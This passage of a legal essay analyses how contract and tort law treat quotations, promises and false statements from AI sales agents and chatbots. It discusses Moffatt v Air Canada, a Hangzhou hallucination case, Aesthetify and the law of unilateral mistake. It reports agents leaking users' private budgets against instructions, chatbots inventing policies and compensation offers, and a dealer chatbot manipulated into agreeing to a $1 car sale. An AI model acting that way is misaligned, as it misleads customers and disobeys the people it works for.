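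The premise also depends on a court considering what this particular recipient knows. Penné supports a widespread German view that courts should read automated declarations like standard terms, as an average customer would understand them. The argument is that companies write both in advance and usually address them to an anonymous public. This fits a ticket machine much better than a language model, which composes each answer during a conversation with one buyer and may have access to that buyer's order history. Penné acknowledges that sellers can already tailor automated prices to individual customers but treats this as the exception. For an AI sales agent it may well be the normal case, and if so, a court has little reason to ignore what the dealer paid last week.

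There is good evidence for the second premise. Gilbert + Tobin describes a study in which AI agents shopped online for a mobile phone. In about 10% of cases they paid substantially more than the user's maximum budget, and with a mid-range budget the rate approached 20%. They also routinely revealed the user's private budget to the seller despite instructions not to, and some paid more than the retail price even when they had the correct price. An employee who overspent that often would soon lose the job. Agents can also fall for tricks that would hardly work on a salesperson. A customer told a General Motors dealer's chatbot to treat every offer as binding, then offered $1 for a new car, and the chatbot agreed.

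However, these were buying agents and a chatbot under deliberate attack, and an innocent buyer's quotation may come from a much better system. The pricing problem doesn't depend on Mik's broader claim that language models cannot reason, which is hard to maintain in 2026, because even a very capable model has to guess if nobody has given it the price list. Conversely, an agent that takes every figure from a database may make fewer pricing errors than a tired employee. According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, Desai and Riedl argue that the technical infrastructure around AI agents constrains them arguably more strongly than the law constrains human representatives. But Kolt (2026) warns that monitoring and incentives may fail with agents that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale. Some agents therefore err in unfamiliar ways while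 others hardly err at all, and the buyer usually cannot tell which kind is answering.

Even if both premises hold, how much to discount a message depends on the message. Let *g* be the number of quotations at a given price that the supplier wants to make, and *e* the number at the same price that result from error. The probability that the supplier wants the sale at that price is then *g* / (*g* + *e*).

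Suppose, with invented numbers, that the supplier sends 10,000 quotations for this pump. In 9,000 cases it wants to sell at €850, and in one case it wants to sell at €90 to clear a warehouse. Employees would quote €850 by mistake ten times and €90 by mistake once. An AI agent would make each of these mistakes ten times as often.

| | Employee | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier wants the sale at €850 | 9,000 / 9,010 = 99.9% | 9,000 / 9,100 = 98.9% |
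| Supplier wants the sale at €90 | 1 / 2 = 50% | 1 / 11 = 9% |

A tenfold increase in errors barely affects the credibility of the ordinary quotation but makes the strange one much less credible. The two buyers are in different positions because the dealer knows that genuine sales at €90 are extremely rare, while the property manager does not and so cannot tell that the AI's errors matter for this message. If the risks are distributed roughly this way, the argument's conclusion is too general. Knowing that the speaker is an AI gives a recipient little reason to doubt an ordinary message, but it should strengthen a doubt that something else has already raised.

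### Who can prevent the error more cheaply

The most serious objection to discounting an AI agent's statements is that the deployer chose the agent. If unreliable agents bind their deployers less, a supplier gains by using one, because it can keep the profitable sales and escape the others by arguing that everybody knows chatbots are unreliable. Discussing Toomey's theory, Hoffman similarly argues that deployers will use agents more aggressively and disclaim more if "my agent did it, not me" becomes a good defence. AI companies' terms of use already disclaim the accuracy of the output and any reliance on it.

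Penné makes the objection in economic terms, using the legal scholar Guido Calabresi's idea that the law should place a risk on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party who can avoid it at the lowest cost. Penné is discussing unclear wording, but the reasoning also applies to wrong prices. The company that uses an automated system knows how it works and what it would cost to change, and can improve thousands of later contracts by correcting one setting. The customer faces a take-it-or-leave-it ordering process and has no access to the software.

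Penné admits that there are no figures on the cost of unclear automated declarations or of preventing them. The conclusion therefore rests on the company's better information and on what Penné calls intuitive considerations. Penné also assumes a system that does only what its user has programmed, so the user can replace a misleading phrase for good. The deployer of a language model has no fixed set of phrases to correct, but it can have an ordinary program check every price before a message goes out. Penné's argument therefore still holds, at least for prices. It is weaker for the many factual questions a customer might ask, because no simple program can check all the answers.

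Defenders of discounting also answer that the easiest way to avoid an error depends on how obvious it is. The supplier would have to build and maintain a check to catch every wrong price, but a dealer who sees a price at a tenth of last week's only has to write "Is that right?", ideally to a person, since the agent may confirm its own figure. If the agent quotes €850 when the supplier wanted €870, the dealer has no reason to suspect an error, and only the supplier can prevent it. Calabresi's principle therefore puts most of the risk on the deployer and leaves the recipient with only the obvious errors.

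The other answer is that a supplier released from its price may still owe the buyer compensation. Like the landlord who mixed up the plot numbers, a German supplier that undoes its quotation for mistake under section 119 of the Civil Code must, under section 122, compensate a buyer who relied on it without having reason to suspect the mistake. Such a rule keeps some pressure on the deployer, though less than having to deliver 100 pumps at €90 would. Whether section 119 covers an AI agent's wrong figure is a separate difficulty.

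The bad reputation of AI does not by itself justify giving an AI agent's statement less weight. If a supplier could rely on that reputation, it would benefit from other companies' careless agents as well as its own. A specific sign of error in the message can justify giving the statement less weight, because the recipient can see the sign and respond to it.

### When the wording is ambiguous

Sometimes the recipient suspects no error, but the words have two meanings. Suppose the agent writes "€850 per pump with 10% discount", which the buyer takes to mean €765, while the supplier insists that €850 is the price after the discount. If the rest of the conversation does not show which meaning is right, an ordinary German court may have to conclude that the parties never agreed on a price, in which case there is normally no contract.

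Penné examines whether the ambiguity should count against the supplier instead. Section 305c(2) of the Civil Code already resolves doubts about the interpretation of standard terms against the party who uses them. Several leading commentaries extend this rule to automated declarations by analogy, and Penné complains that they adopted the idea without testing it. The idea apparently comes from a 1982 article by Helmut Köhler, which was about whether a message full of unexplained codes had properly reached a private customer at all.

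An analogy in German law requires an unintended gap in the legislation and a sufficiently similar case. The gap is hard to show because the drafters of the Civil Code deliberately left out a general rule that unclear words are read against their author. They could not decide whether such a rule was a penalty or a guess about what the parties probably meant, but they added that, as a penalty, it might suit certain cases, especially insurance. Penné uses this remark as a "Schlupfloch" (loophole), arguing that automated declarations resemble insurance policies because both address an anonymous public and may put the customer at a disadvantage. Austria's civil code has such a general rule, which Penné takes as a sign that it does no harm. However, a search found no Austrian judgment applying it to an automated declaration.

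Penné concludes that the analogy is permissible, so the buyer would get the pumps at €765. The historical argument is rather thin, since it relies on one remark about insurance to outweigh a deliberate decision. Penné also concedes that the analogy conflicts with the structure of section 305c and with what its drafters wanted. The economic argument is more convincing, because a supplier can require its agent to end each negotiation with an unambiguous total.

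However, the rule applies only if at least two legally tenable readings remain after a court has used every other means of interpretation. "€90 per pump" has just one reading, so the property manager does not need the rule and the dealer cannot use it to answer the objection that the price was obviously wrong.

### What an AI label tells the recipient

In the European Union, recipients will increasingly know when they are dealing with an AI because the law requires disclosure. Article 50(1) of the AI Act obliges providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI, unless this is already obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person. The notice must be clear and come no later than the first interaction. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026, and the postponements that EU legislators agreed that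 summer mainly concern high-risk systems. Hacker and Holweg class customer-service chatbots as limited-risk, so transparency is the Act's main requirement for them.

A pump buyer who has received such a notice can hardly claim to have trusted a human salesperson's judgement. But the buyer cannot tell from the notice whether the agent takes prices from a database, whether it may grant discounts, how often it is wrong, or whether the supplier will honour the agent's promises. The duty to give notice falls on the provider, which is the company that develops the system or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. That may be the supplier's software vendor rather than the supplier. Because the duty protects natural persons, a buyer whose own software does the purchasing may never receive a notice.

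Article 50 gives the notice no effect in contract law, and it would be odd for a court to treat the notice alone as reason enough to give an agent's statements less weight. Every agent that complies carries the notice, so it does not show which agents are reliable. If the notice did make statements count for less, a supplier would weaken its customers' position by obeying a rule meant to protect them. How much such notices change people's behaviour is an empirical question.

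Hacker and Holweg propose a more informative label. They point out that the EU's E-Commerce Directive requires member states to allow electronic contracts but has no general rule on who is bound by an autonomous system's acts. They would add a rule that a contract does not fail merely because no person reviewed it. They would also bar agents from some transactions or require extra safeguards, for example above €1 million. For all other transactions, they suggest an "authority traffic light". The deployer would choose one of several standard grades of authority and display it as a colour for people and as a machine-readable certificate for other agents. Undisclosed limits would not affect the counterparty.

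Their example is Air Canada's chatbot, which misinformed a passenger about a reduced fare. Under their system, the chatbot could have announced that it was authorized to give information and sell regular tickets but not to grant rebates. Passengers would then have been on notice, and any rebate it promised would have been void. Part of the system's appeal is that the certificate is separate from the conversation. A customer may be able to get a language model to write that it has full authority, but that should not alter the certificate.

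An order for 100 pumps at €850 comes to €85,000, well below the €1 million threshold, so the outcome would depend on the colour. If the label reads "list prices only" and the supplier publishes a list price of €900, the €850 quotation exceeds the agent's authority, as does the €90 one, and a buyer who has seen both the label and the list can rely on neither quotation. If the supplier keeps its price list private, the same label puts almost nobody on notice about €850, because a buyer cannot tell that it is a discount. A dealer who knows the market would still recognise €90 as a discount.

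## Relying on an AI agent's information, promises and authority

Besides the price, buyers rely on an AI agent's statements of fact, its promises and its apparent power to commit the supplier. For example, a supplier's agent might write that the pump is approved for drinking water, that the supplier will replace any pump that fails within five years, and that the agent can agree to this without asking anyone.

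If the pump turns out not to be approved, the buyer will want compensation for costs such as removing 100 pumps from a waterworks. If the promise is part of the contract, the buyer can demand a replacement pump. A statement about company policy can resemble both information and a promise. "We replace failed pumps for five years" describes a practice but also sounds like a commitment to this buyer. Other policy statements promise nothing. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* reports that in April 2025 a support bot at Cursor, an AI coding company, told a developer about a new limit of one device per subscription, which the bot had invented. A customer who cancelled because of that answer would have relied on false information.

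### Two tests of reasonableness

In common-law countries, a claim for a careless false statement is usually one for negligent misrepresentation. The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision from British Columbia, lists what the claimant has to prove:

- the speaker owed the claimant a duty of care;
- the statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading;
- the speaker made it negligently;
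- the claimant reasonably relied on it;
- this reliance caused the claimant a loss.

The speaker must take reasonable care, and the recipient must be reasonable in relying on the information. A buyer can therefore act reasonably and still lose. If the supplier tested its agent thoroughly and the agent still invented the drinking-water approval, the supplier may not have been negligent. By contrast, a company that breaks a contractual promise is normally liable however careful it was.

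Apparent authority instead requires that the deployer did something that led the counterparty to reasonably believe the agent had the authority. The agent's own assurance that it can agree to a five-year guarantee therefore counts for little, as it would from a junior salesperson. *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, an article on customer-service chatbots, contrasts what a chatbot was allowed to do with what the business led customers to believe it could do. It bases the customer's belief on the branded interface, the official service role and the chatbot's conversational assurances. The first two are good evidence because the business created them, but the assurances are weaker evidence because they come from the chatbot itself.

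The same article cites a February 2026 Reddit post about a customer who placed an order for more than £8,000 after a chat assistant offered them 80% off. By putting a chat assistant on its website, a business leads customers to expect answers about delivery and returns, but not to expect that the assistant is authorised to offer a discount that large.

Strictly speaking, apparent authority concerns human representatives, and American law treats an AI agent as a tool. But a court still has to decide what the deployer led customers to expect from the tool, which is nearly the same question it would ask about a human representative's apparent authority.

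### Moffatt and the bereavement fare

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt visited Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the chatbot about bereavement fares, reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers who needed to travel immediately or had "already travelled" could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to a page on the same website where the airline stated that it did not accept applications after the journey.

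Moffatt also phoned the airline that day and learned that each flight would cost about C$380 at the reduced rate. There is no evidence that the employee said anything about applying for that rate afterwards. Moffatt bought a ticket to Toronto for C$794.98 and, a few days later, a return ticket for C$845.38. Moffatt then applied for the refund well within the 90 days. In February 2023 an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed out the link.

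Moffatt had no lawyer and did not name a legal basis for the claim. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, treated it as negligent misrepresentation. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers said this meant, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

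Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule on the linked page. Rivers replied that the airline had not explained why that page was "inherently more trustworthy" than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. He therefore found Moffatt's reliance reasonable. Finally, the airline cited terms in its tariff but never submitted the relevant part.

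Rivers awarded C$650.88 in damages, the difference between what Moffatt had paid and what the flights would have cost at the reduced fare. Interest and tribunal fees brought the total to C$812.02. Two C$10 errors in the decision's arithmetic appear to have left Moffatt C$20 short. Moffatt received roughly the discount the chatbot had described, so a claim based on a promise would have yielded about the same sum. In the pump case the two claims could yield very different sums, because the cost of removing unsuitable pumps has little to do with the cost of replacing broken ones.

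The decision is famous but carries little legal weight. In a mailing list message titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, the law professor Hedley (2024) called it a "low-level decision" that analysed the problem rather superficially. Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care, but did not examine how it had built or tested the chatbot. The airline had provided no information about this, so it is unclear whether the chatbot used a language model.

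A better-prepared airline might have made a stronger argument from the link in the chatbot's answer, which led to the page that contradicted it. Still, people follow links to learn more, not to check whether the answer they have just read is false. The pump buyer who ignores a contradictory data sheet is in a weaker position than Moffatt, because a commercial buyer should read the data sheet before installing 100 pumps.

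### The chatbot that promised 100,000 yuan

The Hangzhou Internet Court in China reached the opposite result in a case about a general-purpose chatbot. On 29 June 2025 a user named Liang asked it about applying to a university, and the chatbot described a campus that did not exist. When Liang objected, the chatbot insisted it was right and, according to City News Service's *AI chatbot promised user US$14,000. Court says it doesn't have to pay*, wrote, "If the generated content is incorrect, I will compensate you 100,000 yuan." When Liang showed it the university's official admissions information, the chatbot admitted its mistake and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He did, claiming 9,999 yuan from the company that developed and operated the chatbot.

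The court dismissed the claim, and neither side appealed. Press reports from January 2026 made the ruling widely known, but CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026) dates it to December 2025 and adds that the court had not published the full judgment. The most detailed account of the reasons is Zhejiang Fazhi Bao's *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026), a newspaper report on what it calls China's first lawsuit over an AI "hallucination". By this account, the court held that an AI has no legal personality and so cannot make a declaration of intent itself. It gave four reasons why the promise was not the company's declaration either:

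- Without legal personality, an AI cannot be the company's messenger, agent or representative.
- The company had not used the model as a tool for setting or conveying its own intentions.
- General social attitudes and business practice did not yet give the user grounds for reasonable reliance on such a randomly generated promise.
- There was no evidence that the company had ever indicated that it was willing to be bound by what the model generated.

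Taken alone, the first reason would release every deployer from every message its agent sends. The others depend on the facts, and they seem to protect a pump supplier much less, because it sets up a sales agent to make offers to customers. How much less depends on how one reads the second reason, which CTILS describes as a lack of evidence that the company had used the chatbot to convey a *specific* intention to pay compensation. A supplier whose agent invents a five-year guarantee had no specific intention to give one. If Chinese courts required such an intention even in sales, they would come close to the human-intent standard, under which a message binds the deployer only if a person intended it.

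The court assessed the false information separately, as a possible civil wrong. It classified the chatbot as a service, not a product, so the company was liable only if it was at fault. A provider must strictly screen out content that the law prohibits. It must also warn users prominently that answers may be wrong, and use industry-standard technical measures to make the answers more accurate. The court found that the company was not at fault. The company had displayed warnings on the welcome page, in the user agreement and in the chat interface. It also used retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system looks up documents and gives them to the model before it answers.

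Liang also failed to prove a loss. He said that the false information had made him miss a chance to apply and spend effort checking it, but he provided no evidence, and the court found that the answer had not materially affected his decisions. There is even less sign that he relied on the promise. The chatbot made it after he had told it that the campus information was wrong, so he already expected to be able to claim on it. He does not seem to have done anything because of the promise except sue.

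### Why the results differ

The most important difference is probably the channel. Air Canada put its chatbot on its own website to answer customers' questions about Air Canada. The Chinese company offered a general assistant that answers questions on any subject, and nobody would expect each answer to be a business communication from its developer. Legal experts quoted in a later report on responsibility for false AI information, Zhejiang Fazhi Bao's *AI提供不实信息，有没有责任？* (2026), also stressed that the case concerned a general-purpose application rather than a more accurate one built for a particular industry.

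The subject matter supports this distinction for the statement about the campus, but not for the offer of compensation. An airline knows its own refund rules, whereas a chatbot developer has no special knowledge of a university's campuses. But the developer does decide for itself whether to offer compensation. If the assistant had answered a question about refunds for its own paid subscription, the case would look much more like Moffatt's. Even then, it would be odd for any company to offer 100,000 yuan for a wrong answer. Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors* describes an equally unlikely case, in which an AI offered a security guard 100,000 yuan to sign his poetry with its company and proposed a date for the signing.

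Proof of loss only partly explains the different outcomes. Moffatt had bought two tickets, while Liang had apparently spent nothing and so would also have lost under the Canadian test. But the Chinese court had already found that the company was not at fault, so Liang would have lost even if the invented campus had caused him to miss an application deadline.

The warnings mattered mainly as evidence that the company had been careful. The court declined to enforce the promise because of what people generally expect of a chatbot, although the law professor Cheng Xiao, commenting in the first newspaper report, also mentions the user agreement. Rivers did not have to consider any warning.

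A more recent German case suggests that the channel through which a statement is made matters more than the country. Aesthetify, a company that offers cosmetic treatments, had a chatbot on its website for questions and appointments. In April 2025, the chatbot was asked whether the company's two managing doctors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, and it wrongly answered yes. A consumer association, Verbraucherzentrale NRW, sued, and on 12 May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ordered the company to stop making such claims.

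Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked autonomously and that its developers had trained it only on accurate texts from the company. The court replied that the company had set the chatbot's task and could control it. After the association complained, Aesthetify had easily stopped the false answers with an extra instruction and a filter for the German word for specialist. The court expressly did not decide whether a company is also responsible for false answers that a user provokes with leading questions.

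The case is about unfair competition, and the association did not have to prove fault or a loss to obtain the order. A patient suing for compensation would face further hurdles. According to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), the court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, and the judgment was not yet final in June 2026. The lawyer Marian Klingebiel, writing in *Liability for AI* (2026), nevertheless thinks the principle may apply in other areas of law, including to false statements about prices and delivery. DLA Piper (2026) similarly sees early signs that judges will treat a chatbot's statements like any other content on a company's website.

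### When a disclaimer makes reliance unreasonable

Most chatbots come with a warning. In the Hangzhou case, the warning was that the content was for reference only and that users should check it carefully. If such a warning made all reliance unreasonable, deployers could avoid liability for false information by adding one line to the chat window.

An American defamation case shows that warnings can help limit what a reader may reasonably infer from an AI's statements. The journalist Fred Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise the complaint in a lawsuit, and it falsely replied that the complaint accused the radio host Mark Walters of fraud and embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI, ChatGPT's developer. The court held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the output as stating "actual facts", according to Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer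 OpenAI* (2025). MLex's *US judge hands win to OpenAI, finding Georgia radio host wasn't defamed* (2025) reports that ChatGPT had "repeatedly warned" him that it sometimes gives inaccurate information. But Riehl was not an ordinary reader. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025), he already knew about the lawsuit, had seen ChatGPT make mistakes before, and found out within an hour and a half that the summary was false.

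Two German courts have refused to assume that everybody reads AI output so sceptically. Aesthetify argued in Hamm that consumers know chatbots make mistakes and therefore check their answers. The court found no basis for this. It thought that many consumers place particular trust in computer-generated answers because they regard machines as less prone to error than people, but it cited no studies for this empirical claim. Its other argument, which does not depend on that claim, was that Aesthetify would hardly have chosen the chatbot to communicate with customers if they generally distrusted it.

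Google made a similar argument in LG München I (2026), a Munich case about the AI summaries above its search results. One summary had linked a publishing house to dubious business practices after confusing it with other companies. Google said users could follow the links and knew they should not trust AI blindly. The court answered that a speaker remains liable for a false statement even if readers could disprove it with further research. The summary was self-contained and did not indicate that it might be unreliable, so users had no reason to check. The court added that the summaries would be much less useful if everyone had to verify them. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, welcome the ruling as the accountability society needs.

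The statement harmed the publisher but was not made to it, so the case does not directly determine when a customer may rely on a chatbot. But the point about usefulness applies even more strongly to a sales agent, because a supplier that invites customers to ask the agent questions can hardly object when they believe the answers.

The American and German decisions are compatible if the effect of a warning depends on what the recipient can do with it. "AI can make mistakes" appears under every answer, correct or not, so the pump buyer cannot tell from it whether to doubt the drinking-water approval or the opening hours. With "Check the data sheet before using this pump for drinking water", the buyer learns what might be wrong and how to check it, and has little excuse for ignoring the warning. Riehl was closer to the second case, because he received warnings in the conversation and already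 knew enough about the lawsuit to question the answer.

A disclaimer's prominence also affects whether a supplier can rely on it. Paddy Power could not rely on an unusual clause in the middle of 45 pages of small print, and a supplier probably could not rely on a chatbot disclaimer placed the same way. When the stakes are high, a standing notice may not be enough. The Hangzhou court expected providers to give direct and immediate warnings in certain situations where users have major interests at stake. High stakes can also count against the recipient. A waterworks that wants to install 100 pumps should ask for the approval certificate whether or not the chat window contains a warning.

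General accuracy warnings are also poorly suited to promises. The supplier can make the five-year guarantee true by honouring it, but cannot make a false statement about drinking water true. To prevent reliance on a promise, a notice should state the limits of the agent's authority, for example that only the sales department can grant guarantees. A buyer who has read this cannot reasonably believe that the agent's guarantee binds the supplier, however confidently the agent repeats it.

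### Signed proof of the agent's authority

Notices like this work for people, but a buyer's software may never look at them. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose a way for software to check an agent's authority. Their proposal extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, which many websites already use to let people log in with an existing account or give an app access to their calendar. It has four steps:

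1. A person proves their identity to an identity provider, such as Google, which issues a signed digital token about them.
2. The person registers the AI agent with the provider. The agent receives its own token, which can include its capabilities and limitations.
3. The person signs a delegation token that refers to the other two tokens. It sets out what the agent may do, when the permission expires and where others can check whether the person has revoked it.
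4. The agent presents the tokens to the other side, whose software verifies them before dealing with it.

The signature makes the token more reliable than the agent's own account of its powers. The signer creates the signature with a secret key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. If somebody changes a single figure in the token, the check fails.

South and colleagues mainly have in mind agents that use online services for their owners, but a seller could also give its agent a token. The pump supplier's token might allow the agent to sell up to 200 pumps at €800 or more each, with a guarantee of up to two years. The buyer's software would reject the five-year guarantee at once. Limits that are hard to express as figures or lists are harder to check, because no ordinary program can decide whether a free replacement is a "reasonable gesture of goodwill". South and colleagues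 suggest that a language model translate such instructions into precise rules for a person to approve, but they admit that the person may overlook errors in the translation.

A valid token also does not show that the pump is approved for drinking water, because an agent with authority to answer a question can still answer it wrongly. Nor does the token settle who is legally responsible. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) points out that current protocols can establish that an agent had technical permission to act, but not whether anyone validly granted it legal authority. If a trainee at the supplier signs a token for sales worth €2 million, the software will accept it, but lawyers will still have to ask whether the trainee could commit the company. The paper therefore proposes a registry that ties each agent to an identified person or company.

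If the parties have agreed to check the token, a buyer who does not check it may well lose protection. Under section 10 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, if one party follows an agreed security procedure and the other does not, the first can avoid the effect of an error that the second would have detected by following it. South and colleagues describe their system as the digital equivalent of such a procedure. A trading platform could make the check part of its rules, and a buyer who switched it off would then have difficulty holding the supplier to a guarantee that the token excluded.

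Without an agreement, the buyer has a better case. As South and colleagues explain, the law of apparent authority exists partly so that people don't have to investigate every credential before they trade. But the buyer's belief must still be reasonable, and what is reasonable changes with business practice. If most companies' purchasing software checked tokens automatically in a fraction of a second, a company that ignored a token its software had received would look careless. A private customer using a chat window would have a better reason for missing the token, because one that only software can read gives them no warning.

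Even between businesses, courts should be slow to blame the recipient, because a supplier that can write "guarantee of up to two years" into a token can usually program its own system to stop the agent from offering five years.

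## Accepting an offer known to be a mistake

The dealer who paid €850 for a pump last week can suspect that a quotation of €90 is wrong without a warning notice or signed token. But the quotation still means €90, so if the dealer writes "agreed", the outcome depends on the law of mistake.

People normally have to keep their contracts even if they made a mistake when agreeing to them, because otherwise nobody could count on a deal. Common-law courts make an exception for some unilateral mistakes, which are errors made by only one party. A buyer who accepts an offer knowing that the seller made a mistake, which lawyers call "snapping up" the offer, cannot enforce the deal.

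The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Chwee Kin Keong and Others v Digilandmall.com Pte Ltd* (2005), a judgment about printers mistakenly listed on a website at a very low price, gives two reasons for this rule. A buyer who knows that the seller does not intend the stated price cannot claim that they both agreed to it. It would also be unjust to let a buyer who knew of the mistake hold the seller to that price.

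The two reasons usually lead to the same result, but they support different rules. If there was no agreement, the contract is void, meaning it never existed, and the court only needs to determine what the buyer knew. If the problem is injustice, the court can also consider how the buyer behaved, and the contract is voidable, meaning it is valid until the seller has it set aside. The difference matters most to third parties. Suppose the dealer resells the 100 pumps to a builder before anyone at the supplier notices. If the dealer's contract was void, the dealer had no rights to pass on, and the builder may lose the pumps. If it was voidable, a court can protect a builder who bought in good faith.

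### What the hare-skin buyer must have known

The phrase "snapping up" comes from Lord Justice James in *Tamplin v James* (1880), according to the trial judgment in the printer case, the Singapore High Court's *Chwee Kin Keong and Others v Digilandmall.com Pte Ltd* (2004). The buyer in *Tamplin* bought an inn, mistakenly believing that a garden went with it. The sellers did not know of his mistake, so neither side had snapped anything up, and the court made him complete the purchase.

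In *Hartog v Colin and Shields* (1939), the leading case, the buyer knew of the sellers' mistake. The sellers meant to offer 30,000 Argentine hare skins at a price per piece but wrote the price per pound, which would have given the buyer roughly three skins for the price of one. Mr Justice Singleton found that the buyer could not reasonably have supposed that the offer expressed the sellers' real intention, so his acceptance did not make a binding contract.

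In *Hartog*, the judge inferred the buyer's knowledge from trade custom and the earlier talks. Traders normally priced Argentine hare skins by the piece, and the parties had always done the same in conversation and in their letters. The buyer called witnesses, but the judge remarked that they had comparatively little experience of dealing in these skins.

A newcomer to the trade who received the same letter without any earlier discussions might well have been able to enforce it, since a discount of two thirds is not incredible in itself. The mistake was evident from the unit, and an AI sales agent can make the same kind of error. If the supplier and the dealer have always discussed prices per pump and the agent quotes "€850 per crate" of ten, the dealer should notice the unit, even though €850 is a familiar figure.

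Competing offers can provide similar evidence. In the 1971 Canadian case *McMaster University v Wilchar Construction*, a builder left a clause on rising wages out of its tender for a university building. All the other tenders contained such a clause, and the court found that the university knew of the mistake when it accepted the tender.

### The S$66 printers

Digilandmall sold a Hewlett-Packard colour laser printer online for S$3,854. On 8 January 2003 an employee of a related company was using a training template for changing many prices at once and accidentally uploaded its contents to the live system. The upload cut the price to S$66 on both websites that Digilandmall ran and changed the product description to "55". Nobody at the company noticed for five days. In that time 784 people ordered 4,086 printers, and the system confirmed orders automatically.

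Six friends ordered 1,606 of these printers between about 2 and 4.30 a.m. on 13 January. They would have paid S$105,996 for goods worth S$6,189,524. At about 9.15 a.m. a prospective customer asked an employee whether the price was right, and the company promptly took the printer off its websites. It then refused to honour the orders. Of the 784 buyers, only these six sued.

The buyers lost in large part because of their own messages and internet searches. Chwee Kin Keong heard about the printers from a friend, who thought that someone had posted the wrong price. Chwee answered that he hoped the company had not already realised its error. He ordered 100 printers, then emailed 54 friends and business contacts that he did not know "if this is an error" but that there was no harm in trying. Mark Yeow found online that the printer usually cost about US$2,000. He ordered 760 for himself and 330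 for his brother, whom he had woken to tell about the price. The brother had left the purchase entirely to Yeow, so the courts treated the brother as knowing what Yeow knew.

The buyers said they had searched only to work out their profit. The trial judge, V K Rajah, replied that nobody can calculate a profit without finding out the true price, which would have revealed the mistake. When Malcolm Tan, a lawyer, said he had assumed at first that the model might be obsolete, Rajah asked what he would have done with 100 obsolete commercial printers.

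Ow Eng Hwee had the best case. He checked Digilandmall's other website, found the same price there and later telephoned the company to confirm his orders. The Singapore Court of Appeal had "some slight reservation" about the finding that he knew of the mistake, but let it stand. Ow knew that the two websites were related, and the judges thought he should have waited until morning and asked before ordering. A pump buyer who asks the supplier's agent for the same price twice also learns little from the second answer, because both answers may contain the same error.

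### Knowing, suspecting and failing to notice

Both courts decided for Digilandmall but disagreed about what kind of knowledge on the buyer's part makes a contract void. A buyer has actual knowledge if they knew of the mistake, and constructive knowledge if a reasonable person in their position would have known, whether or not they did. Rajah held that either kind makes the contract void. The Singapore Court of Appeal held that only actual knowledge does, because without it a court has no reason to depart from the agreement the parties appear to have made.

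However, the appeal judges gave actual knowledge a wide meaning. A court can infer it from the circumstances, including what a reasonable person would have realised, and need only find that the buyer was probably aware of the error. Actual knowledge also includes wilful blindness ("Nelsonian knowledge"), which means deliberately shutting one's eyes to the obvious. Buyers do not have to investigate every good price, but they should ask if they are aware of a "real reason" to suppose that there is a mistake.

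For buyers who did not actually know of the mistake, the court turned to equity, the body of rules that English courts developed to soften harsh results of the common law. Under these rules, a court can set the contract aside if the buyer had constructive knowledge of the mistake and also behaved improperly, for example by deliberately keeping quiet about a suspicion. A buyer who merely carelessly fails to notice the mistake keeps the bargain, because the parties to a contract do not owe each other a duty of care. The seller's own carelessness does not rule out relief, though the court will take it into account.

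A court may set a contract aside even if the buyer did not know the right price. In *Taylor v Johnson* (1983), which the Singapore judges discuss, a landowner sold about ten acres for $15,000, believing that this was the price per acre. The buyer did not know exactly what her mistake was, but he believed that she was seriously mistaken about the price or the value, and he deliberately tried to prevent her from finding out. The High Court of Australia set the contract aside.

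A rule based on actual knowledge can penalise buyers for checking. The friends' searches helped to prove what they knew, whereas a buyer who orders without looking anything up leaves no such evidence. Wilful blindness covers only some of these buyers. For errors that attract a mass of orders, Rajah suggested that buyers who could have discovered the mistake with a simple search on the same screen might have to prove that they did not know of it. That would be hard on a genuine novice, but it would stop buyers from gaining an advantage by not looking.

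Rajah also observed that the internet offers "intimate insights into realtime thought processes". This is even truer of a sale through an AI agent, because the supplier will often have a transcript of the whole conversation. If a dealer asks the agent to confirm quickly, "before someone changes the price", his request is evidence that he knew the price was a mistake.

English courts have a simpler rule. *Unilateral Mistake in the English Courts* (Cartwright, 2009) explains that their established approach treats actual and constructive knowledge alike. If the buyer knew or ought to have known that the seller did not intend the stated term, there is no contract on that term. This protects careless sellers better than the Singapore rule, but an honest buyer who is slow to notice the mistake can lose the bargain.

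### Mistakes about terms and about background facts

The hare-skin and printer sellers were mistaken about a term of the contract, the price. English courts do not help a party who intends the terms but is mistaken about the facts behind them, even if the other side knows of the mistake. This distinction goes back to *Smith v Hughes*, and *Statoil v Louis Dreyfus* (2008) shows how strictly the courts apply it.

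Statoil had sold Dreyfus a cargo of liquefied petroleum gas and was claiming demurrage, a charge for delay in unloading a ship. Unloading had finished on 24 October 2006, but Statoil's analyst misread the documents and calculated the claim as if it had finished on 13 October. Dreyfus's negotiator noticed the error, discussed it with colleagues and decided not to mention it. The companies settled for a little over $100,000.

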